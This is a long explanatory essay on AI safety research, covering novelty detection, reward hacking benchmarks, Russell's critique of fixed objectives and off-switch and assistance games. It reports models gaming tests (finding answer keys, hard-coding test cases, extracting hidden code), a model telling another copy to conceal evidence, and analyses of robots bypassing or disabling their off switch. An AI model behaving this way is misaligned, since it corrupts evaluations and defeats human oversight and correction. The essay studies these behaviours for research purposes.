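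One way to handle unknown unknowns is to detect when the model has failed. Dietterich's group had trained a program to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 types, so that biologists could judge the health of the water. The program did well on test images of those types, but real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and it had to assign each of these to one of the 54 types. The group tried letting it decline to answer when its confidence was low. When the two error rates were set equal, it rejected over 20% of the insects it should have classified and accepted over 20% of the objects outside the 54 types. In a separate test with letters of the alphabet, a dedicated detector of unfamiliar inputs did better than a confidence rule, but to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to wrongly flag half of the familiar ones.

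Another idea comes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who observed that people usually know several ways to do something, so if one fails they can try another. SATzilla, a program for a class of logic puzzles, briefly runs two puzzle-solving programs, then uses a learned rule to choose among seven for the remaining time. It solved 92% of a set of 1,490 puzzles with a limit of 1,200 seconds each, while the best single program solved 80%. Logic puzzles suit this method because a program can check whether a solution is correct. Dietterich noted that collections of machine learning models lack that advantage.

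### What had worked by 2024

Eight years after the address, Dietterich's *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) reported mixed progress, much of it in detecting unfamiliar objects. Researchers score a detector by the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. On a test with 80 familiar classes and 20 new ones, two standard methods that look for images far from the training examples scored 0.51 and 0.44. A simpler rule, which treats an image as new if the network's highest raw output for any class is low, scored 0.72. Scores across several harder tests ranged from 0.73 to 0.91.

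Dietterich thinks the simple rule works because its score depends mostly on features the network already recognises. His group found this by blurring the main object in a picture and watching which parts of the network responded. The network, in his words, "doesn't detect novelty, it detects the absence of familiarity," so an elephant with wings would still pass as an elephant. He called large models trained on as much data as possible a revolutionary improvement because they can represent nearly everything their designers know about, but warned that what they have learned may be unreliable.

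In his undated slides *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich graded the field against the habits of air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier crews. He gave autonomous AI an A for keeping track of its situation, a B for detecting anomalies, a D for explaining them and an F for improvising solutions. Teams of people and AI did better at improvising, with a D, but worse at keeping track of the situation, with a C, because of poor interfaces and communication.

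Bundy had taken comfort from the people who called off false missile alarms, but Dietterich's slides include cases in which people failed to stop a mistaken attack. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American crew trusted a Patriot missile system that misidentified a returning British jet as an enemy missile, and two people died. During the Iran-Iraq War, an Aegis ship defence system and its crew misidentified a civilian airliner as an attacker and killed 290 people. Dietterich concluded that nobody should deploy AI without making sure that the human organisation around it is highly reliable.

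### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

In 2016 research on reward hacking was mostly theoretical, and the practical examples were programs exploiting glitches in video games. Ten years later, testers routinely find it in the most capable models available. A model told to make code pass its tests may search for the answer key, or write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

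Amodei and colleagues had suggested "trip wires", loopholes that designers deliberately leave open to see whether a system uses them. Several recent benchmarks work similarly. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven AI agents were given machine learning tasks that each contained an optional shortcut, and judges classified 57.1% of the submitted solutions as reward hacking. The rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's low figure is misleading because it ran no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs, and its rate in the others was 46.8%. Adding a prompt about the validity of results reduced the overall rate by only about six percentage points.

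Other tests give very different numbers. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *SpecBench* (2026), which covers long programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 hacked 84.0% of the time on one set of tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a comparison across 21 games, found that a model's rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test it came from.

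The difficulty of succeeding honestly may explain part of the difference. In *Breaking Bad* (2026), models that failed repeatedly concluded that they couldn't succeed honestly, and then cheated. The researchers found a pattern in the models' internal activity that grew stronger as failures accumulated. Weakening it slightly reduced the rate of cheating from 97% to 39%, and weakening it moderately kept the model trying honest fixes for longer. Weakening it further ended the cheating, but only because the model no longer recognized its own failures.

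*SpecBench* also supports one of the 2016 predictions. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more severe in agents that act over longer periods, and in *SpecBench* the gap between the score an agent was pursuing and its real performance widened as the agent had more steps. But their definition of an accident requires harm, and most of these tests caused no harm beyond a distorted score.

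Scores can matter a good deal, though, when people use them to judge how dangerous a model is. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. In one case, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended on what it did with those attempts:

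| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it fell short of the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. According to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, OpenAI's own documentation for the model also acknowledged instances of cheating on tasks.

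METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was overt, because a company that catches cheating would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Amodei and colleagues had given the same warning about their trip wires in 2016, writing that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it, and go on doing harm in less obvious ways.

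## Russell's case against fixed objectives

Amodei and colleagues treated a wrong objective as one of several ways for a design to fail. Stuart Russell thinks the mistake is giving a machine a fixed objective at all. He argued this at length in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and more briefly in the essay *If We Succeed* (2022). His conclusion, that people could permanently lose control of their machines, is close to Bostrom's, but his argument starts from everyday engineering practice.

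### The standard model

In what Russell calls the standard model, people define an objective and build a machine that optimises it. A route planner, for example, gets a cost function and a destination and looks for the sequence of turns with the lowest cost. For a reinforcement learning program, the objective is the reward. Russell points out that other fields work the same way. Control theorists minimise cost functions, such as one that adds up an aircraft's fuel use and its distance from the planned course. Statisticians minimise expected loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions. Operations researchers maximise rewards, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. In each case somebody chooses the quantity first, and the optimisation proceeds as if that choice were correct.

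Russell traces the idea that intelligence means achieving one's objectives to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about means and not about ends. He thinks this is a reasonable account of human intelligence, because the objectives people pursue are their own. AI researchers then applied it to machines. But a machine benefits people only if it achieves their objectives, and the machine's objectives match theirs only if the people who wrote them left nothing out.

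In Go, the objective given to the machine matches what people want, because the rules define winning completely. Recommending a medical treatment is different because the patient, the family, the doctors, the insurer, the hospital and the taxpayer all have preferences that bear on the decision, and nobody knows them all at the start. Russell believes that once AI systems leave the laboratory, there is very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly.

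Economists face a similar problem with contracts, which can't cover every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts, since both have to translate what they intend into terms that somebody can implement. The comparison is partly reassuring, because most incomplete contracts work well enough when the parties can renegotiate and courts can fill the gaps, but an incomplete objective is most dangerous when nobody can revise it.

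### Why better machines make it worse

Russell argues that a more capable AI system produces a worse outcome when its objective is wrong. In *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, the slides for a talk, he writes, "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" He reasons that a weak optimiser does little damage, while a strong one finds solutions that its designers never considered.

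The full argument begins with power, which in the standard model means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. If people build machines that surpass them, the machines will be able to achieve their objectives against human opposition. If people have also specified those objectives imperfectly, the machines will use that ability for something people don't want. They may also act in advance to prevent interference with those objectives.

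Russell's argument doesn't require a machine to become conscious or develop its own goals. The objectives, he writes, "will be ones that we ourselves have inserted". He compares the situation to the genie who grants three wishes, where the third wish is always to undo the first two. The argument also doesn't require a moment at which AI overtakes human intelligence. Russell doubts there will be one, because abilities vary so much between systems. A search engine remembers very well but can't plan, and the opposite is true of a chess program.

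Russell's premise is that people can hardly ever specify an objective whose pursuit is guaranteed to be good for them. He concludes that the standard model makes a future under the control of misaligned machines "almost inevitable". But the lack of a guarantee does not make disaster nearly certain, since many things work without one. To reach his conclusion, he also needs a reason to think that small errors in an objective generally lead to very bad results.

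### What happens to the variables left out

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) considers a system that optimises a function of n variables but whose objective depends on only k < n of them. He writes that the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable.

This happens because variables compete for the same resources. Suppose that a community divides 10 units of resources between food, a, and clean water, b, and that the true value of a division is

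ln a + ln b

The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount each time a quantity doubles, so each extra unit matters less than the last. It also falls without limit as the quantity approaches zero, which suits goods people can't do without. The community tells a machine to maximise food but forgets to include water.

| Food, a (the machine's score) | Water, b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
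| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |

Starting from 2 units of food, the machine at first does what people need. The division is best at 5 units each. After that, the machine's score keeps rising while the true value falls, and by 8 units of food the whole gain is gone. A machine that could move only three units would have stopped at the best division. This illustrates Russell's point, because that machine differs from the disastrous one only in capability.

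Working at Russell's research centre in Berkeley, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but limited resources make it impossible to have more of everything. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving its score on that objective.

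"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could take a little more from it and use the resources to raise its score. This needn't be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is a disaster. Let U(s) be the person's true value for a state s, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that the state is feasible. The first condition is that for every level of value u, the set

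{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which here means roughly that it doesn't stretch off to infinity. In other words, anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction ends up with something either impossible or undesirable. The second condition is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. When both hold, the true value eventually drops to u or below, however low u is and whatever method the robot uses.

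The first condition would fail if the community valued a division at a + b, because people would accept any loss of water in return for the same amount of food. They would be equally happy with any split of their 10 units, so the machine could do no harm by moving them around. The second condition would fail if a pipe that the machine couldn't touch always delivered one unit of water. The true value would then never drop below 2.20.

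Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, given some technical assumptions, the first condition holds when each additional unit of an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it takes. This is true of many things people value. The second condition is more open to doubt, because laws, physical limits and other people often prevent the complete sacrifice of one thing for another.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found two ways to avoid the harm. The first is to require the robot to leave every omitted attribute as it is. This is an ideal form of the side-effect penalties that Amodei and colleagues considered, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to be hard to build reliably. The second is to let people change the objective at regular intervals, since the theorem also depends on the objective staying the same. In the example, people would ask for food at the start and stop the machine,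 or give it a new objective, once each good had 5 units. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't hinder them when they rewrite its instructions. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

So the theorem applies only when nobody revises the objective, but most designers watch the results and correct it. Russell's argument therefore also needs the claim that a capable machine would act too fast to be corrected or would resist correction. His remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to accept correction.

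### Modest targets and small errors

The machine in the example is designed to get as much food as possible, but a more sensible designer might ask for a fixed amount. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, tests Russell's 2014 claim against this case. In its example, an AI could make 10 widgets by the conventional method, 15 by an efficient one, or vastly more by taking over the world. If the AI's goal is to maximise production, taking over is the best option. If its target is 15, it seems to have no reason to do anything unusual.

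But production varies from day to day. Suppose the system's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Its expected score is then

−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

An ordinary factory that averages 15 widgets with a variance of 4 scores −4. If the system takes over its suppliers and cuts the variance to 1, it scores −1. The system again has an incentive to gain control, and it now pushes the uncertainty of its own output to an extreme. The incentive is far weaker, though, because perfect control could add at most 4 points to the ordinary factory's score. A fairly small penalty for interfering with suppliers would outweigh that gain. Modest targets make Russell's problem much easier to manage, though they don't remove it.

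A second question is whether an objective must leave something out to be dangerous. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work, though insightful, considers too limited a range of objectives. Designers might instead write an objective that responds to everything people care about but is simpler than their real values.

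Cross and colleagues studied machines whose values match people's in almost every state of the world. In one example, a machine sets two switches at a railway junction. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to making one of them turn, and 0 to making both turn, because they would crash. The machine gives the first three outcomes the same values as people do but gives the crash 1.0, so it will cause one if it optimises well enough. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, a machine can be this dangerous while being wrong about only one state. If some states are perfect, it must be wrong about more. With 100 states, of which nine are perfect, it would have to be wrong about at least ten, undervaluing all nine perfect ones and overvaluing the worst.

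These results show that a catastrophic error can go unnoticed, not that it is likely to. Most single mistakes would be harmless, such as scoring a slightly delayed train 0.6 instead of 0.7. But an optimiser looks for the state with the highest score, so it pursues whichever state the designers overrated most. A large world also offers many more chances for such a mistake than a junction with four possible settings.

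Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to Russell's claim that disaster is the normal result. They give conditions under which virtually any fixed objective defined by outcomes leads to catastrophe once the machine pursuing it is capable enough. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

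Under the same conditions, incompetent behaviour is safe. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot that maximised a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues therefore argue that this kind of failure comes from too much competence, whereas Bundy had argued that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb. They also prove that limiting a machine's abilities by the right amount produces valuable results, much as the food machine did most good when it stopped halfway. They acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective. Their result is about a machine that knows its environment very well and actually maximises its objective, and no existing system fits that description exactly.

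### Recommender systems

Russell's main real-world example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its objective is often to maximise clicks. Russell notes that a system can do this by learning what people want, but also by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict, and he calls the result a catastrophe.

An example shows how the second strategy could produce more clicks. Suppose a site shows a reader one story a day for 100 days. If the stories are calm and varied, the reader clicks on 30% of them, or 30 in total. If the site starts with ten days of angry partisan stories, he clicks on only 20% of those. But suppose his tastes then shift, so that he clicks on half of the similar stories in the next 90 days. The total is then 2 + 45 = 47 clicks. A system that maximises total clicks over the 100 days will therefore choose the angry stories, while one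 that maximises the chance of the next click will choose the calm ones, because 30% is more than 20%.

Russell's explanation applies to systems that plan ahead. Software that only ranks stories by the chance of an immediate click has no incentive to change readers' preferences, although it may do so by accident if readers come to like whatever they see most often.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use recommender systems to illustrate their theorem. Their imaginary designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but includes only the first two in the objective. The total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens with any other pair of attributes. Because the users are invented, the calculation gives no evidence of how far real platforms have gone along that curve.

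The evidence is mixed. In a 2021 simulation by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a reinforcement learning program learned to polarise its users with early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more reliably. That supports the logic of Russell's claim, but the simulated users changed their tastes because the researchers had programmed them to. Around the 2020 US election, Meta and a group of academics randomly assigned some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in their political polarisation.

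The experiment counts against the popular claim that these algorithms quickly polarise people. It is weaker evidence against Russell, because three months without the algorithm may not reverse the effects of years with it, and the researchers measured political attitudes, not how predictable people's clicks had become. Even a clear change would be hard to judge, because people's preferences change for many reasons, and Russell admits that it is unclear whether a machine should serve a person's present preferences, their later ones or some average. For example, a reader who has come to enjoy angry stories may be satisfied with the feed.

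### Do language models have objectives?

Russell wrote *If We Succeed* in 2022, before ChatGPT. He described language models' understanding as brittle and "often parrot-like", and he expected AI to move back towards systems built from separate parts with clear meanings, based on logic and probability. Instead, the leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks trained first on human text, and it is not obvious that the standard model describes them.

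A route planner searches for the best route each time somebody uses it. With a language model, the optimisation happens in training, and the finished network may not represent the reward at all, just as a spam filter doesn't aim to reduce its error rate. On this view, reward shapes a system's behaviour without becoming its goal, so results about machines that maximise a fixed objective don't apply. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) supports part of this objection by arguing that a trained system does not, in general, satisfy its training objective, which is at best a proxy for what its developers wanted.

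The objection weakens Russell's argument as he stated it, but it doesn't show that language models are safe. If training doesn't reliably instil the intended objective, developers may not know what the system will pursue instead. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that training steers behaviour strongly, but that a finite amount of feedback can't guarantee that a model has learned the intended objective or will behave well in new conditions.

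Russell replies that a network trained to imitate human text may learn to pursue the goals people had in writing it, such as winning an argument, selling a product or making somebody love them. People don't want a machine to have most of these goals. The reply is plausible, though imitating a salesman's letter does not require a lasting desire to sell. It also changes his argument, since in 2022 he held that the dangerous objectives would be ones people had deliberately put in, and nobody chose the goals a network picks up from text.

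Some experiments show Russell's pattern in language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained a reward model to imitate human judgments and then optimised language models against it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes their 2023 results: the reward model's score kept rising, while true performance peaked and then declined, as in the food example. However, "true performance" here meant the score from a second, fixed model that stood in for human judges. Training without an explicit reward model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites 2026 work on a method that trains a model directly on people's choices between answers, which can also end up with an implicit objective that misrepresents their preferences.

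Another theoretical result, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), suggests that even a small error in a reward can keep a system from its goal. In the paper's example, the reward is correct everywhere except at one useful state on the way to the goal, where it is wrongly set to a twentieth of the goal's reward. The system receives the goal's reward once, then must spend a long time in an ordinary state that gives little reward. If the goal gives 100 and each round takes 1,000 steps, reaching the goal averages about 0.1 per step, while staying at the useful state gives 5 per step. A system that maximises its average reward will therefore never go on to the goal.

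The tests of reward hacking from 2025 and 2026 give some support to both sides. Many models cheated, which fits Russell's argument, but how often a model cheated varied with the setting. A system with a fixed goal of maximising its score should cheat wherever it notices that cheating would raise its score. The uneven results look more like a collection of habits that different situations trigger, although models may also differ in how well they spot each loophole.

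Russell's argument probably applies more to some kinds of training than to others. Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives based on outcomes from those based on actions, such as copying what people do, and their theorem covers only the former. But a system that only copies people can't do what no person knows how to do, such as curing a disease with no known cure, and they think the great promise of superintelligence depends on rewarding outcomes. The more developers reward a language model for outcomes, the more closely its training resembles the standard model Russell criticizes.

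## Machines uncertain about their goals

Russell's remedy also tests his diagnosis. If machines are dangerous because they treat a faulty objective as certainly right, a machine that is unsure what people want should be safer, and it should be possible to show why. In *Human Compatible* he proposed three principles for building one:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
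2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

The first principle gives the machine no interests of its own, so it has reason to preserve itself only as far as that helps people. The second departs most from earlier practice. Russell recalls that in the 1980s AI researchers accepted that a machine is uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but still assumed that it knows its objective perfectly. The third principle's definition of behaviour includes commands, choices, inaction, and the objects and institutions people have made.

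### Assistance games

The mathematical version of these principles is the assistance game, which its inventors first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. It has two players, a human and a machine. In each state s the human takes an action aᴴ, the machine takes an action aᴿ, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

The parameter θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the machine has only a probability for each possible value. It still has to maximise the expected total reward, so it needs to work out θ from what the human does.

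Suppose a kitchen robot assigns equal probability to its owner wanting tea or coffee, and she reaches for the coffee filters. If she does this on 90% of the mornings she wants coffee and 10% of the mornings she wants tea, the robot's probability for coffee rises from 0.5 to 0.9. She may also put the filters out on purpose because she knows the robot is watching. This possibility distinguishes an assistance game from ordinary learning by observation, where the person behaves as if nobody were there.

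Uncertainty about θ changes the machine's behaviour only if the machine can learn more about θ. Otherwise, it can replace the possible rewards with their average and treat that average as a known objective, as in the standard model. Russell's proposal therefore depends on the machine continuing to get information from people while it runs.

The framework also applies to variables that designers forget to mention. Russell cites work showing that a machine unsure whether people care about something will generally avoid disturbing it. A cleaning robot of this kind would tend to go around the vase even if nobody had written a penalty for breaking it.

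### The off switch

Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it can't win games once it is off. Russell and three co-authors studied whether uncertainty removes that incentive. The robot in their paper, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), *The Off-Switch Game*, has a plan worth U to a human, where U is negative if the plan would harm her. She knows U and the robot doesn't. It moves first and has three options:

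- carry out the plan without giving her a chance to stop it, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the plan and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off.

If the human judges correctly, she allows the plan when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting is then worth U or 0, whichever is larger. Since the robot doesn't know U, it compares averages:

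- waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)];
- the better of acting and switching off is worth max(E[U], 0).

Because max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, its average is never smaller than E[U] or 0. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the plan helping and some to it harming.

Suppose the robot gives the plan an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she stops the plan in the bad case. Although the robot is fairly confident, it does better by leaving the switch alone. The extra 4 points are the value of what it learns from her decision. If lightning pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to leave it working.

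Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, she blocks a good plan or allows a bad one that often, and waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This falls below 4 when e is greater than 1/3, and the robot then does better by bypassing her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has good information about what it should do and the toddler's judgment is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show him a big red off switch.

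They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is

σ² × S − |μ| × P

Here S measures how strongly the human's chance of allowing the plan rises with its value, and P is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is unsure and her decisions reflect what is good for her. It is less worthwhile when the robot has a strong opinion that she often overrules.

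A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because then it couldn't pick a sensible plan to propose. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss grew when it had more plans to choose from. They concluded that oversight is probably harder to secure for machines that make complex decisions.

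### When the machine's model is wrong

The proof assumes that the robot's probabilities are right. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported, Carey (2017) asked what happens if a programmer gets them wrong.

In his example, a machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and each is equally likely, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that someone has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. If so, the machine calculates that the risky option is worth 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about θ and still learns about it from the human, but this doesn't change its choice, because by its formula the risky option is better either way. If the human tells it to shut down halfway through, it carries on, because by its calculation,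 stopping could lose up to 54 points.

In 5% of cases, the machine has both the wrong formula and the bad value of θ, and each of these cases loses 50 points. This lowers the average by 2.5, which outweighs everything the machine can gain in the other cases, where no outcome is worth more than 2. The machine is uncertain about θ but not about the formula that contains it.

Carey then tried some obvious repairs. If programmers make the machine obey every shutdown command without evaluating it, the human can ask for the safe option and shut the machine down whenever it chooses the risky one, which raises the average result to 0.9. This fails if the machine can avoid the place where the switch works, because a faulty machine will do so. Programmers could reward the machine for shutting down, but a large reward makes a working machine shut down too.

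Designers could also make the machine indifferent to being shut down, by giving it the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected for carrying on. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists indifference alongside uncertainty as one of the main approaches to the shutdown problem. Carey found that a simple version of indifference was brittle. The machine leaves the switch alone if interfering with it would slightly reduce its reward, but interferes if doing so would slightly increase its reward, for example by letting it reuse the switch's parts.

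Russell's group had already proposed a check for faulty models, in which a machine follows human instructions for a trial period, tests how well its model predicted them, and defers to humans permanently if the predictions were poor. Carey answered that some errors would pass the check. For example, a machine that records a good action and a bad one as the same action will predict the human's choices perfectly throughout the trial, and may then do the bad one every time.

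He wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would still work if the rest of the system were badly wrong. He did not conclude that Russell's approach is useless, and he thought a machine with such a module could probably be described as an assistance game. The disagreement is about what uncertainty is for. Uncertainty about its goals gives a well-built machine a reason to accept correction, but an off switch is needed mainly for badly built machines.

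Mistakes in the machine's model of the human cause similar trouble. Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses through a blunder. A machine that assumed people always act rationally would conclude that he wanted to lose. To learn preferences from behaviour, the machine needs a fairly accurate account of how people think and make mistakes, and nobody has a complete one.

### When the machine has nothing left to learn

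Yudkowsky and his colleagues raised a different objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. Waiting for the human's decision is valuable because the machine learns from it. That value shrinks as the machine learns more about her in other ways.

In the earlier example, suppose the robot has watched the human for a year and is now 99% sure that the plan is worth +10. Acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the chance that she errs, so the robot stops waiting once she errs more than about 2% of the time. That threshold was 33% when the robot was 80% sure. If it were completely certain, any chance of her making a mistake would be enough for it to stop waiting.

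The robot may not need to wait for this to happen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the original example, waiting for the decision of a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 6.8. If the robot could find out the plan's value by reading her emails and be wrong only 1% of the time, disabling the switch first would be worth 7.88.

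Russell's supporters can reply that this is harmless, because a machine that has correctly learned what people want will do what they want, and overriding their mistakes helps them. That reply is fair if the machine's probabilities are accurate and the human doesn't know some fact about the world that the machine lacks. But a machine with a faulty model may become certain of something false, and it can't detect the fault from its own calculation. The objection is therefore strongest when combined with Carey's.

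One could also reply that people's preferences keep changing, so the machine will never finish learning them. Russell agrees that they change but considers this an open problem for his approach, partly because a machine might reshape people's preferences, as he thinks recommender systems do.

### When people and machines see different things

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, drops this assumption.

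In their main example, an assistant obtains some code to delete files on a person's computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The code is written for old or new systems, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
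| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This policy is worth 1 overall. The assistant does better by running old code without asking and asking only about new code, which is worth 1.75. The person then knows from a request that the code is new.

So a machine that shares the person's goals, working with a perfectly rational person, can do best by sometimes denying her the chance to stop it. Garber and colleagues prove that the old result still holds if she knows everything the machine knows, or if the machine can tell her everything it has observed. In the example, full communication would raise the value to 2, with the assistant always asking. But partial improvements can make the assistant ask less often. This happened in a variant of the game when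 the person got more detailed information about her own computer, although the value rose from 1 to 4/3.

None of this harms the person if the numbers in the table capture everything she cares about, but they may not. She might, for instance, want a say in what happens to her computer even when asking lowers the score. Garber and colleagues left open whether their examples resemble common situations. They kept other simplifying assumptions, including that asking itself carries no penalty. Freedman and Gleave had already shown that the original result depends on this assumption. If interrupting the human took more than 4 points off the score, the robot with the plan worth +10 or −20 would go ahead without her.

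Carey and Everitt proved in *Human Control* (2023) that, under four conditions, a CIRL machine never keeps running when an attentive human would ask it to stop. Two of the conditions are that people never request an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what they have observed, and few real workplaces would meet both.

### Assistants in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, typically with at most about ten possible goals and tasks such as collecting lemons in a small grid. Planning under uncertainty about a goal takes an enormous amount of computation, and the machine also needs a model of how a person will respond to it.

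Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, moved to the building game Minecraft in *AssistanceZero* (2025). A person builds a house block by block from a plan, helped by a software assistant that can't see the plan. Both receive +1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

A standard reinforcement learning method failed to train a useful building assistant. Most of the assistant's early changes were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own changes helped slightly, but the researchers warned that such an assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building and placing the blocks itself. That incentive is a small example of the misspecified objectives Russell warns about.

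Their own method separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through sequences of moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess. The researchers trained the assistant with simulated people, based partly on 18 recorded sessions with five builders. Simulated people who built almost perfectly predicted real people's behavior poorly, and assistants trained with them did worst. The best simulated people combined imitation of the recordings with planning. These results support the objection that an assistant is only as good as its model of the human.

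Over 1,000 simulated games, the researchers compared the result with an assistant trained to imitate a skilled human helper, a method closer to the way companies train chatbots:

| Assistant | House completed | Changes made by simulated person | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Trained by imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained by assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

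They then tested it on 16 real people. Each built the same house five times: once for practice, and then, in random order, alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, the new one 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer changes with the new assistant than when building alone. Several were impressed that after a person broke one or two wrong blocks, the new assistant would break the other wrong ones itself.

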